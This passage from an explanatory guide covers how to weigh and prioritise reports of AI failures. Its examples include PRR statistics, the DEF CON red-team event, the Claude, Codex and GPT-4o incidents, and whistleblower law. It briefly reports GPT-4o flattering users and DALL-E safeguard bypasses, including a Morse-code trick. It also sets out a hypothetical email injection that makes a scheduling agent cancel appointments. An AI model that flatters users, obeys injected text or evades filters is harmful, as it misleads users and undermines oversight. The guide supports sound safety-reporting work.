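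A fault in one model can also hide a similar fault in another, which drug researchers call masking. If an older model also deleted files, and 300 of the 20,000 complaints about other models mentioned this, the new model's PRR would be exactly 1. Qi and colleagues removed all reports about the drugs that dominated their data and recalculated the remaining ratios, which changed by a factor of about 2.35. An AI company could do the same by leaving out reports about any model with a known fault.

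### What publicity does to the count

Publicity alone can produce almost the same PRR. Suppose the new model deletes files no more often than the others, and four of its first 2,000 complaints mention deleted files. A viral post about the model then prompts 26 more people to report deleted files. With 30 mentions in 2,026 complaints, the PRR is 7.4.

Drug-safety researchers call such a surge the notoriety effect. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* also describes the Weber effect, in which reports rise soon after a drug goes on sale and then decline. Reports about a new AI model probably follow a similar pattern, so it would be fairer to compare its first month with the first months of earlier models.

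Lawsuits can distort the numbers far more than a news story. In the US data, the HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil had a reporting odds ratio (a measure similar to the PRR) of 158 for osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue. But lawyers had submitted 84.5% of the cases, during mass litigation over the drug. When Qi and colleagues recalculated the ratio using only reports from health professionals, it fell to 6.3. In the Canadian and Japanese data, where reports were solicited less, it was 6.2 and 10.5.

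The researchers looked for reporters whom the litigation was less likely to have influenced, and chose doctors. Deleting only the lawyers' reports wouldn't have been enough, because reports that law firms solicit can also arrive through patients or manufacturers. Doctors may be better observers than other people, but they were useful here mainly because fewer of them were reporting because of the litigation. An AI developer could similarly recalculate a PRR using only complaints from before a news story, from countries where few people saw it, or from sessions confirmed in the server logs.

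The tenofovir ratio stayed well above 2 after this correction. Publicity had greatly exaggerated the association but hadn't necessarily created it. A triager who dismisses every complaint that follows a viral post could miss a real failure.

### Judging strangers' reports at DEF CON

Organisers of public red-team events can set rules for how strangers gather evidence. At the first Generative Red Team event at DEF CON, in 2023, organisers invited visitors to attack several companies' chatbots. At the second, in 2024, 495 people produced 200 flaw reports about OLMo. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review, and the panel had two days to judge them.

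The reviewers asked whether a flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether the behaviour contradicted the model's documentation. They made quick checks first and gave a full review only to reports that passed. Volunteers acted as advocates for the participants, explaining rejections and helping them improve their reports. The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

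Software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't mislead the panel by showing only the runs that failed. In spot checks, reviewers found several reports whose arguments didn't match the recorded data, and they could establish this without knowing anything about who sent the reports.

McGregor and colleagues nevertheless want future programs to filter submissions by the sender's past success, partly to keep such people out. Their own account includes a good reason for caution, because a reputation filter applied on the first morning might have excluded a participant who later did well. He was a security engineer who began with single-prompt jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. After several discussions he learned what the panel wanted, and he won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work.

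The event also showed the risk of counting reports. Participants could mass-produce variations to collect the $50 awards for single prompts, so forty such reports might contain one idea. But many reports turned out to reflect the same unexpectedly permissive safety-filter setting. A panel that sent back each jailbreak as insignificant, without looking at them together, could have missed it.

Some of the lessons concerned the people judging the reports. A participant with a policy background found that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. The model's documentation could be read as supporting this use, and the organisers changed it. They had legal experts available to help, but most participants were hackers who tested similar things, and the public would send more varied reports. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer with nobody qualified to judge failures in a field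 should consider making the model refuse requests in that field.

McGregor and colleagues most wanted to add a way for participants to label each output, for example as safe or unsafe. The automated scoring tools at the event were more confusing than useful. Human labels would let an organiser compare several people's judgements of the same output, which is necessary for measuring how reliable those judgements are. They give no figure for how often two reviewers agreed.

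### Estimating accuracy from agreement

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how accurate several raters are when nobody knows the right answers. It starts by treating the majority verdict on each item as correct and measuring how often each rater matches it. It then recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to the raters who matched more often, and measures each rater against the new verdicts. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

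A small example shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Ana, Ben and Chloe label the same large set of transcripts as harmful or harmless. Ana and Ben agree on 77% of them, Ana and Chloe on 68%, and Ben and Chloe on 62%. Assume that they make mistakes independently, that each does better than guessing, and that each is equally accurate on harmful and harmless transcripts. Define a rater's skill as twice their accuracy minus 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. For any two raters, twice their agreement rate minus 1 then equals the product of their skills:

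- Ana × Ben = 0.54
- Ana × Chloe = 0.36
- Ben × Chloe = 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives Ana's skill squared, which is 0.81. Her skill is therefore 0.9 and her accuracy is 95%. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 80% for Ben and 70% for Chloe.

These estimates can overturn a majority vote. Suppose half of the transcripts are harmful, and Ana calls one harmful while Ben and Chloe call it harmless. Ana's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 19 (95/5) in favour of harm. Ben's and Chloe's verdicts have ratios of 4 and about 2.3 against it, which multiply to about 9.3. The transcript therefore has a 67% chance of being harmful.

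The method fails badly when raters share an error. Suppose Ben and Chloe learned the same mistaken rule about what counts as harmful, so they always give the same answer and are right only 70% of the time. Ana, who is still 95% accurate, agrees with each of them on 68% of transcripts, while they agree with each other on every transcript. The same calculation then gives an accuracy of 100% for Ben and Chloe and only 68% for Ana.

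If a company used two copies of one language model as judges, they could easily produce this result. Testing the judges on transcripts with known labels would quickly expose the mistaken rule. The method also needs several people to judge the same items, so it works for a review panel but not for ordinary users, who each describe a different conversation.

### When users were right about Claude

In August 2025 people began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that this looked like normal variation at first, but Anthropic eventually found three separate bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour on 31 August, affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Another corrupted some outputs of three models. The third, a compiler bug, affected Haiku 3.5 for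 almost two weeks.

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted it took too long to notice the problems. Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025) that by 12 September it had identified the causes and taken measures against each. It closed the incident five days later.

Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of hardware, and each bug produced different symptoms at different rates. The company called the result "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Adding all the complaints together can hide a fault that affects only some servers. If a fault triples complaints from servers that handle 5% of traffic, total complaints rise by only 10%, which could easily look like normal weekly variation. Sorting the complaints by server would make the increase obvious, but users can't see which server answered them.

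Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept erasing earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetful and repetitive, with odd choices of tools |
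| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic started investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March, but at first neither its staff's use of the tool nor its evaluations reproduced the faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that some employees were using different versions from the public. The bug that erased reasoning appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Several code reviews and automated tests had also missed it.

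Weeks of testing had found no problem with the instruction to write less. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop in quality. Small drops are hard to detect. An engineer needs roughly 2,900 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that a success rate has fallen from 80% to 77%, if the two versions get different tasks. Thousands of people using the tool all day attempt far more tasks than that, but they record the results much less carefully.

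Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that, before publishing these findings, Anthropic had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said the company had gaslit them. Like a handful of clean replays, the clean internal evaluations were only weak evidence against the complaints, because they were unlikely to catch these faults.

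The number of complaints gave Anthropic a reason to investigate, but the company says specific evidence helped it find the causes. It thanked the people who had used the tool's feedback command or posted reproducible examples. One user, Stella Laurenzo, published an audit of 6,852 session files and more than 234,000 tool calls. The audit showed that Claude had become more inclined to start editing code without researching the problem first. InfoQ notes that the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic found, although the company's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit.

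The complaints were less reliable about why Claude had gotten worse. Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models and that it lowered the reasoning effort to shorten long delays. But it still chose to trade quality for speed, so users who suspected a deliberate change were partly right.

Outside tests also disagreed on how large the decline was. Nolan reports that the head of one security firm said his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. The security company Veracode found that the newest Claude model introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its test tasks, compared with 51% for an older one. The two tests measured different things, and neither result contradicts the evidence that something had gone wrong.

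### When complaints rise without a large fault

OpenAI investigated a similar wave of complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025 and reached a different conclusion. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no large problem that could explain a steady decline. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this answer, but its investigation was unusually thorough. All employees switched to the same setup as customers, and a dedicated group spent a week proposing causes and testing them one by one. A new feedback command let engineers trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the answer, and they were soon triaging more than 100 issues a day.

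They did find several small faults. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. Codex also became less accurate when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. A user who reported a sudden line of Korean was therefore right, even though the popular claim that Codex was getting steadily worse had little support.

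Similarly, users complained that tasks were taking longer even though average response times had improved. In a few of the sessions they submitted, engineers saw the model retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. An average can improve while some people's experience gets worse, so a good average isn't enough to close an individual report.

Users can also become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied about 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and can say that both are bad. It used only pairs of models that hadn't changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs with plenty of votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

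The same voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. But in 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often as before. This suggests people could still tell which answer was better but expected more from both. Chen and colleagues allowed for the difficulty and language of the prompts, but their data didn't include the prompt text. People may also have asked harder questions in ways the difficulty labels missed.

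These voters' standards rose together, even though they couldn't see the models' names before voting and had no need to copy one another. Complaints may therefore not be independent even when each has a different author, wording and date. A developer that received steadily more complaints about an unchanged model could wrongly conclude that something had broken.

Comparing models helps here too. The upward trend affected nearly all the frequently judged models, and when Chen and colleagues subtracted the trend in votes on other models, the average monthly rise shrank from 1.40 points to 0.19. A developer could keep an old, unchanged model available for blind comparisons. If ratings of both models fall together, the users have probably changed. If only the current model's ratings fall, that model needs investigating.

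Claude Code had a natural comparison of this kind in 2026, because the three changes didn't affect people who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API. Rising expectations should have gradually increased complaints from both groups. The bug that erased reasoning should have caused a jump in complaints about forgetfulness after 26 March only among Claude Code users.

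## Reports from staff

Users can describe what a model did in their own sessions. An employee may also have seen the training runs, the unpublished test results and the meeting in which managers decided to release the model despite those results. Reports from staff are therefore often very informative, but they are also hard to check because outsiders can't directly verify what happened in a meeting. The person who receives the report may have a conflict of interest if it would delay a launch they manage.

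Suppose an engineer reports that the company knew before release that its coding agent deleted backups. A triager can start with three questions:

- **What could this person have observed?** Someone who tested the agent could have seen the failed runs. Someone in another department probably heard about them from a colleague.
- **What record would exist if the claim is true?** Failed runs leave logs, and a release decision usually leaves messages, a ticket or minutes.
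- **Who without a stake can check it?** The agent's product manager has a reason to find nothing. A director, an outside evaluator or a regulator has less of one, but may need help to find the right records.

Source credibility and evidence can differ between parts of a report. An engineer may have watched the agent fail a test in May without knowing that another team fixed the fault in June. The logs would then confirm the failure but not the accusation that the company released a model it knew to be faulty. If the engineer instead says that the company skipped a test, the evidence is a missing record, and whoever checks needs to know which records should exist.

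### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

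OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release. Standard evaluations generally looked good, and people seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some experienced staff who had spent time talking to the model said it "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no pre-release evaluation tracked it. The company went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

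The software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of the evaluations and A/B tests. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, is more sympathetic to the people who had to decide. Models often seem odd during development for reasons that are hard to work out, and the decision-makers had to weigh the testers' unease against a very large number of good scores.

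Those scores deserved much less weight than their number suggests. An evaluation that doesn't measure sycophancy gives about the same result whether or not the model is sycophantic, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and running many such evaluations adds little evidence. The A/B test was a poor check too, because many people like being agreed with. It also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of rating as a training signal, so a model that had learned to please raters would do well on the test.

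How much the testers' unease should count depends on how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. OpenAI doesn't report this, and GPT-4o had received only about five major updates, so even a complete record would have been short. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers object to 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the good ones. An objection then raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 25%. If testers instead object to half of the good updates, an objection raises the probability only to 12%.

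Neither figure justifies cancelling an update, but 25% would easily justify a few days' delay, and even 12% probably would. OpenAI could have asked the testers for the conversations that had bothered them, then written 200 prompts in which a user announces a bad plan or a mistaken belief. If the old model had endorsed the plan or belief in 20% of cases and the new one in 35%, the difference would have been far too large to attribute to chance. The testers' judgement was a good reason to run such a test, even though it only weakly predicted the result.

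The testers are easy to overrate in hindsight. The public knows about their unease because this update went badly, and would probably never have heard about similar unease before an update that caused no trouble. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on the basis of qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. To apply that rule sensibly, the company would need to record each objection before launch and check later which ones were right.

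### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model, in his spare time. Jones didn't work on the tool, and Microsoft told TechTarget that he wasn't on any of its dedicated red teams. His job gave him little inside knowledge of the product, but most of his claims didn't require it.

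On 1 December 2023 he told his managers about a way around DALL-E 3's safeguards and, on their instructions, filed a report in Microsoft's internal security system. According to GeekWire, Microsoft replied the same day that the system monitored threats to the company's own network and accounts, suggested that he try OpenAI's website, and closed the case. He wrote to OpenAI on 9 December and heard nothing. Five days later he published an open letter on LinkedIn, which he deleted after his manager told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded it.

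Jones wrote to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general in January 2024. Microsoft and OpenAI both replied publicly that they had investigated and that the technique he shared did not bypass their safety filters. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) quotes his example that the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualised image of a woman. CNBC successfully repeated his tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft engineer flags Copilot Designer concerns* (2024).

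The companies' denial and CNBC's result are compatible. The denial concerned a technique for defeating the filters, but an ordinary prompt can produce a harmful image without one. A reader who took the denial as an answer to all of Jones's claims would have dismissed one that anyone with an account could test. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reports that Microsoft blocked several of the prompts within days of the March letters, but that the tool could still produce violent car-crash scenes.

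Jones also claimed that both companies had known about the problems before they released the product. CNBC couldn't test this by typing prompts, and its success in generating the images doesn't make the claim much more likely, since a company can release a faulty product without knowing about the fault. Microsoft and OpenAI hold the pre-release test results and internal messages that would show whether the claim is true.

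The first closure was a routing error that could happen to any report. The security team may have been right that the matter was outside its remit, but Jones then had to find the right recipient himself, at another company. Microsoft never withdrew the product, and Jones kept his job, according to *Shane Jones*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports AI company staff who want to raise concerns. OpenAI later thanked him publicly for a different finding, that people could use Morse code to get images the system refused to make when asked in English.

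### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot model LaMDA was sentient. He had been testing it for discriminatory language. As evidence he published a conversation, edited together from several sessions, in which the model called itself a person and described a fear of being switched off. Google said its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. It put him on leave and dismissed him in July, saying he had broken its confidentiality rules.

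Lemoine had used LaMDA at length when hardly anyone outside Google could, so he was well placed to report what it wrote. Google could also check his transcript against its logs. But a model trained on human writing may describe feelings whether or not it has any, especially if the questions assume that it does. In the published conversation, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed that it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. LaMDA would have been about as likely to give the same answers if it were not sentient, so they were very weak evidence that it was.

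Lemoine's job title added very little support to his claim, because engineers can find out how a model produces a sentence, but their training doesn't equip them to tell whether it feels anything. He also said that his opinion rested on his religious beliefs. News reports nevertheless identified him as a Google engineer, which may have influenced readers much as a famous name influenced the peer reviewers in the earlier experiments.

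Google also had an interest in the answer, so its denial was not strong evidence either. Independent researchers with access to LaMDA would have avoided that conflict of interest, but they would still have had no agreed test for sentience. They could have tested what statements LaMDA produced about itself, as with the user who calls a chatbot a trapped spirit. A company may well want to treat such statements as a flaw because they could mislead or distress users.

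### Grievances and financial interests

An employee who dislikes their manager has a reason to make an accusation even if it is false. In Bayesian terms, the grievance raises the probability of hearing the claim when it is untrue, which lowers the claim's likelihood ratio. The grievance has much less effect on how strongly a document counts as evidence if an investigator can find that document independently.

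Suppose an accusation of hidden test failures has a 10% prior. An employee with no grievance would make it 60% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false, a ratio of 12. An employee who has just lost a promotion would also make it 60% of the time if it were true, but 30% of the time if it were false, a ratio of 2. Each of them then tells the investigator where to find a test log, and the investigator finds it on the company's server. Let the log be 45 times as likely to exist if the accusation is true, whoever mentions it:

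| Evidence | No grievance | Grievance |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's word | 57% | 18% |
| The employee's word and the log | 98% | 91% |

The grievance lowers confidence in the accusation by 39 percentage points when the accusation rests on the employee's word, and by about seven once the investigator has the log. A triager who hears that the sender is "disgruntled" should therefore ask where a record can be found before deciding.

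An aggrieved employee could forge a printout, just as any reporter could forge a log they supply. The employee could also choose the one alarming message from a discussion that ended sensibly. An investigator should therefore retrieve the original from the server and read the messages before and after it.

Financial incentives can make a report more or less credible. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects in large cases, which gives people a reason to exaggerate. But it pays only if the case succeeds, so they also have a reason to bring documents. Many employees of AI companies own shares that would lose value if a serious accusation proved true. If one of them makes such an accusation, money is unlikely to be the motive, so their word deserves somewhat more weight. Colleagues who own shares have a financial reason to stay silent,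 so their silence is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

The recipient's motives need the same scrutiny. If a company with a product to protect says "We investigated and found nothing", that is also a bare assertion. The company can strengthen it by showing an outside evaluator which tests it ran and the results.

### Named and anonymous reports

AI developers don't appear to publish validity rates for staff reports either, so the closest evidence comes from general corporate hotlines, where employees mostly report things like harassment, theft and conflicts of interest. NAVEX, which runs hotlines for thousands of employers, publishes annual benchmarks showing that investigators have typically substantiated roughly half of the reports from people who gave their names and a little over a third of the anonymous ones.

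If investigators substantiate 50% of named reports and 36% of anonymous ones, the odds of substantiation are about 1.8 times as high for named reports. The difference is real but modest, and a company that ignored anonymous reports would discard many true ones.

Some of the gap probably comes from how the reports were investigated. "Unsubstantiated" covers both claims that investigators disproved and claims that they couldn't pursue because nobody answered their questions. If investigators couldn't pursue 28 of every 100 anonymous reports but could settle all the named ones, they would have substantiated 36 of the 72 anonymous reports they could settle, or 50%, the same rate as for named reports. The two groups may also report different things, since people are more likely to hide their names when they accuse someone powerful. The employer also usually decides what counts as substantiated.

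A two-way channel removes part of the disadvantage of anonymity by letting investigators question someone whose name they don't know. But in a small team, the details that make a report easy to check can also identify its sender. If only four people could see a training run, quoting its log narrows the suspects to those four. An employee may leave the quote out for that reason, so missing detail is weaker evidence against an anonymous staff report than against one from an ordinary user.

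Koivula and Koch's guide to EU whistleblowing law describes two services for people who aren't ready to report. AIWI's Third Opinion lets insiders put questions to experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. Psst, a nonprofit, stores insiders' accounts of their concerns in encrypted form, and they can choose to be contacted only if others raise similar ones. Because people deposit their accounts separately, matching accounts are less likely to be copies of each other.

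### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets rules for incident reports and protects some staff who raise concerns about advanced AI models. AGORA's archive of AI laws includes the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The anti-retaliation rules apply to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

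The company must send the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and anything it has done in response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those whom the report accuses. This helps guard against a manager burying a report, although the board also has an interest in the company's success. The law doesn't require the company to let anyone independent check the claim.

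The law guarantees this channel to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company is breaking the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A sycophantic chatbot or a sexualised image would almost certainly not qualify.

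A covered employee can also report to California's attorney general or a federal authority. The company may not retaliate if the employee had reasonable cause to believe the report. If the employee sues over a dismissal, for example, and shows that reporting contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, identifies several gaps in the law. The law doesn't cover contractors, although AI companies often use them for red-teaming and safety evaluations. Someone who reports in good faith but can't show reasonable cause may use the anonymous channel, but has no claim under this provision if the company identifies and punishes them. The law doesn't explicitly forbid companies to try to identify anonymous reporters. The state's fine for retaliation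 is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large AI company, although a successful lawsuit could cost it more. LawAI also points out that California's older whistleblower law still protects employees outside the covered group if they report a breach of SB 53 or any other law.

From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The law doesn't require the summary to include how many reports proved correct, the figure a triager would most like to have.

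### The EU AI Office's channel

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened its own whistleblower channel in November 2025. Reports go to the regulator, so the company under suspicion doesn't control the investigation. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. The two channels differ in other ways too:

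| | SB 53 internal channel | EU AI Office channel |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The developer | The regulator |
| Open to contractors | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Main subject | Catastrophic risk and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the EU AI Act |
| First response | Within the monthly updates | Receipt confirmed in 7 working days |
| Later responses | Monthly status updates | Whether the office is competent, in 14 working days; feedback in 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases |

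The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where people can send documents and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) says that three staff members receive all the reports and need the sender's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which had given limited advice on the channel's policies, said it couldn't verify how well these protections worked in practice.

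The channel opened before the EU's Whistleblower Directive covered reports of AI Act breaches, which it was due to do from 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect in late July postponed several duties for high-risk systems, but McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026) mentions no delay to whistleblower protection. Koivula and Koch had warned that some member states might be slow to add this protection to their national laws, so employees should check the law in their own country before reporting. People who work outside the EU can also use the channel, but the directive protects them only if EU law governs their employment.

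The directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their report, even if the investigation finds no breach. An employer who punishes someone after a report has to prove that the punishment was unrelated to it. The directive's preamble also says that a person's motives for reporting should not affect whether they are protected. That fits the calculation above, because an employee with a grievance may still know where the log is.

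Members of the public have a separate route, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires them to give their identity and contact details. A user harmed by a fault therefore can't report it anonymously, although a contractor who saw the same fault in a failed test can.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent model providers its first formal requests three weeks later. If an engineer reports the name and date of a test, even anonymously, the office now has something specific to request from the company.

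## Choosing which reports to investigate first

A triager with 40 open reports and time for ten has to put them in order. Sorting by probability alone puts well-documented trivia at the top, and sorting by how bad each claim sounds puts the wildest stories there. A better rule uses both, along with the time that a check takes:

priority = probability valid × harm avoided by acting now ÷ cost of checking

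The middle term is the extra harm that would occur if investigators left the report in its place in the queue. A serious flaw in a feature that the company is switching off tonight scores low, because waiting would add little harm. A moderate flaw in an update that reaches every customer on Friday scores much higher on Thursday than a week later, when customers already have the update.

### An anonymous 5% against a famous 68%

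Suppose a famous reporter with the veteran's record writes that a chatbot is rude to users who correct its spelling. The same morning, an anonymous message claims that the company's coding agent erased a customer's database. The triager gives the first report a 68% chance of being valid and the second 5%. The harm figures are the invented ones from the threshold example, 10 hours of an engineer's time for a minor flaw and 2,000 for a serious one:

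| | Famous reporter, rude output | Anonymous reporter, erased data |
|---|---|---|
| Probability valid | 68% | 5% |
| Harm avoided by acting now | 10 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Cost of checking | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Priority | 6.8 | 50 |

The anonymous report goes first, although it is probably false and takes twice as long to check. It would stay first unless the probability that it is true fell below about 0.7%. Both reports are worth checking eventually because both score above 1, the point at which the benefit of a check equals the effort.

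In this rule, a reporter's record affects only the probability. In the earlier examples, a strong record raised that probability from 10% to 68%, a factor of about seven, while the two harms here differ by a factor of 200. Reputation will therefore seldom decide between a trivial problem and a serious one. It matters much more when the claimed harms are similar. If the famous reporter had also reported an erased database, that report would score 680 and should go first.

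Following the rule means accepting many investigations that find nothing, because 19 out of 20 claims like the anonymous one will turn out to be false. A manager who judges triagers by how often their investigations find something will push them towards reports of rude chatbots.

The formula also assumes that a check will settle the question. If the check would detect a real failure only half the time, the triager should halve the score. For a rare failure, the triager can either accept a weak check or run hundreds of replays.

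### When the harm figure is a guess

One objection to this rule is that nobody knows whether an erased database does 2,000 hours of harm, and anyone who learns the rule can claim a catastrophe. Suppose someone writes that an agent is about to shut down a hospital network, and the triager enters a million hours of harm. Even if the claim has only a one in 10,000 chance of being true and takes two hours to check, the report scores 50, the same as the erased database. Sending ten such messages takes almost no effort, but checking them takes 20 hours.

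Severity bands limit this. The triager chooses from a short list, such as 10, 200 or 2,000 hours, based on what the evidence would establish if it were genuine. With a ceiling of 2,000 hours, the hospital claim scores 0.1. But the ceiling gives a real catastrophe the same severity as a lost database, so a company might add a higher band that a triager can use only if a second person agrees.

The probability that a report is true should also fall as its claim becomes more extreme. If a tenfold increase in the claimed harm made a report ten times less likely to be true, exaggerating the harm wouldn't give the report higher priority. Triagers can't rely on this for AI failures, though, because some claims that sounded absurd in early 2026 had come true by the autumn.

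A quick first check, like the five-minute reading suggested earlier for reports below a reputation threshold, probably helps most. If five of 100 alarming reports are valid, investigating them all at two hours each would take 200 hours. A five-minute log search that passes 90% of the valid reports and 10% of the others would cut the total to about 36 hours and still catch 4.5 of the five on average. Reports from people who exaggerate would mostly take five minutes each instead of two hours.

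### The coordinator's decision tree

Security teams have long had to choose which reports to investigate first without good figures for harm. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details. If the maker doesn't answer, or many products share the flaw, the finder can ask a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) for help.

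CERT/CC's method for setting priorities, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), uses decision trees. An analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action. A company writing a fix, a customer installing it and a coordinator deciding whether to get involved face different decisions, so SSVC gives them different trees. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination* sets out seven questions for coordinators:

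| Question | Possible answers | Answer that favours getting involved |
|---|---|---|
| Is the report already public? | Yes, no | No |
| Has the reporter tried to contact the supplier? | Yes, no | Yes |
| Is the report credible? | Credible, not credible | Credible |
| How many suppliers does it affect? | One, multiple | Multiple |
| Is the supplier responding? | Active, unresponsive | Unresponsive |
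| How useful is the flaw to an attacker? | Laborious, efficient, super effective | Super effective |
| How much does it affect public safety? | Minimal, significant | Significant |

A flaw is "super effective" if an attacker can automate the attack and each target is valuable. The tree's three outcomes are "decline" (take no action), "track" (watch for changes) and "coordinate" (act, for example by reproducing the flaw or notifying suppliers).

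Based on the first two questions, CERT/CC declines a report that is already public or whose sender hasn't contacted any supplier, unless the flaw affects multiple suppliers, is rated "super effective" and has a significant effect on safety.

Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text in an email can make one company's scheduling agent cancel hospital appointments. The attack has to be written separately for each hospital and gains the attacker little, so its usefulness is "laborious". The researcher has told the company privately and heard nothing. If CERT/CC finds the report credible, the tree's outcome is "coordinate". If the company replies and starts working on the problem, the outcome becomes "decline", although the flaw is just as dangerous, because a coordinator has little to add when the supplier is already acting. The ranking rule's middle term is based on the same reasoning.

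The question about attackers fits accidents poorly, because an agent can delete backups without anyone attacking it. An AI developer could replace that question with one about how many users are likely to encounter the failure. CERT/CC encourages other coordinators to adapt the tree, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has its own version.

### What makes a report credible

At the credibility step, the reporter gets the benefit of the doubt. CERT/CC's *Report Credibility* tells analysts to presume that a report is credible and then look for reasons to disqualify it, because a little wasted work is better than rejecting a legitimate report. Confirmation by the vendor or an independent analyst is enough to treat the report as credible. Otherwise, the analyst weighs signs such as these:

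| For credibility | Against credibility |
|---|---|
| Specific about what is affected | Vague about products, versions or conditions |
| Enough detail to reproduce the flaw | Mostly raw output from a tool |
| Describes how an attack would work | Just a link to a video or images |
| Includes working exploit code or steps | Conspicuously misuses technical terms |
| States the impact accurately | Makes extraordinary claims without matching evidence |

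Almost everything on CERT/CC's list concerns the report itself. A sender's history of poor reports is listed as an additional sign against a new one, but a history of good reports isn't listed as a sign in its favour. The famous researcher's email about hidden test failures would do badly by these criteria. CERT/CC considered listing poor grammar but decided against it because many reporters aren't native speakers of the recipient's language.

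Analysts judge whether the vulnerability exists separately from what the reporter says it could do, although more extreme claims still call for more scepticism.

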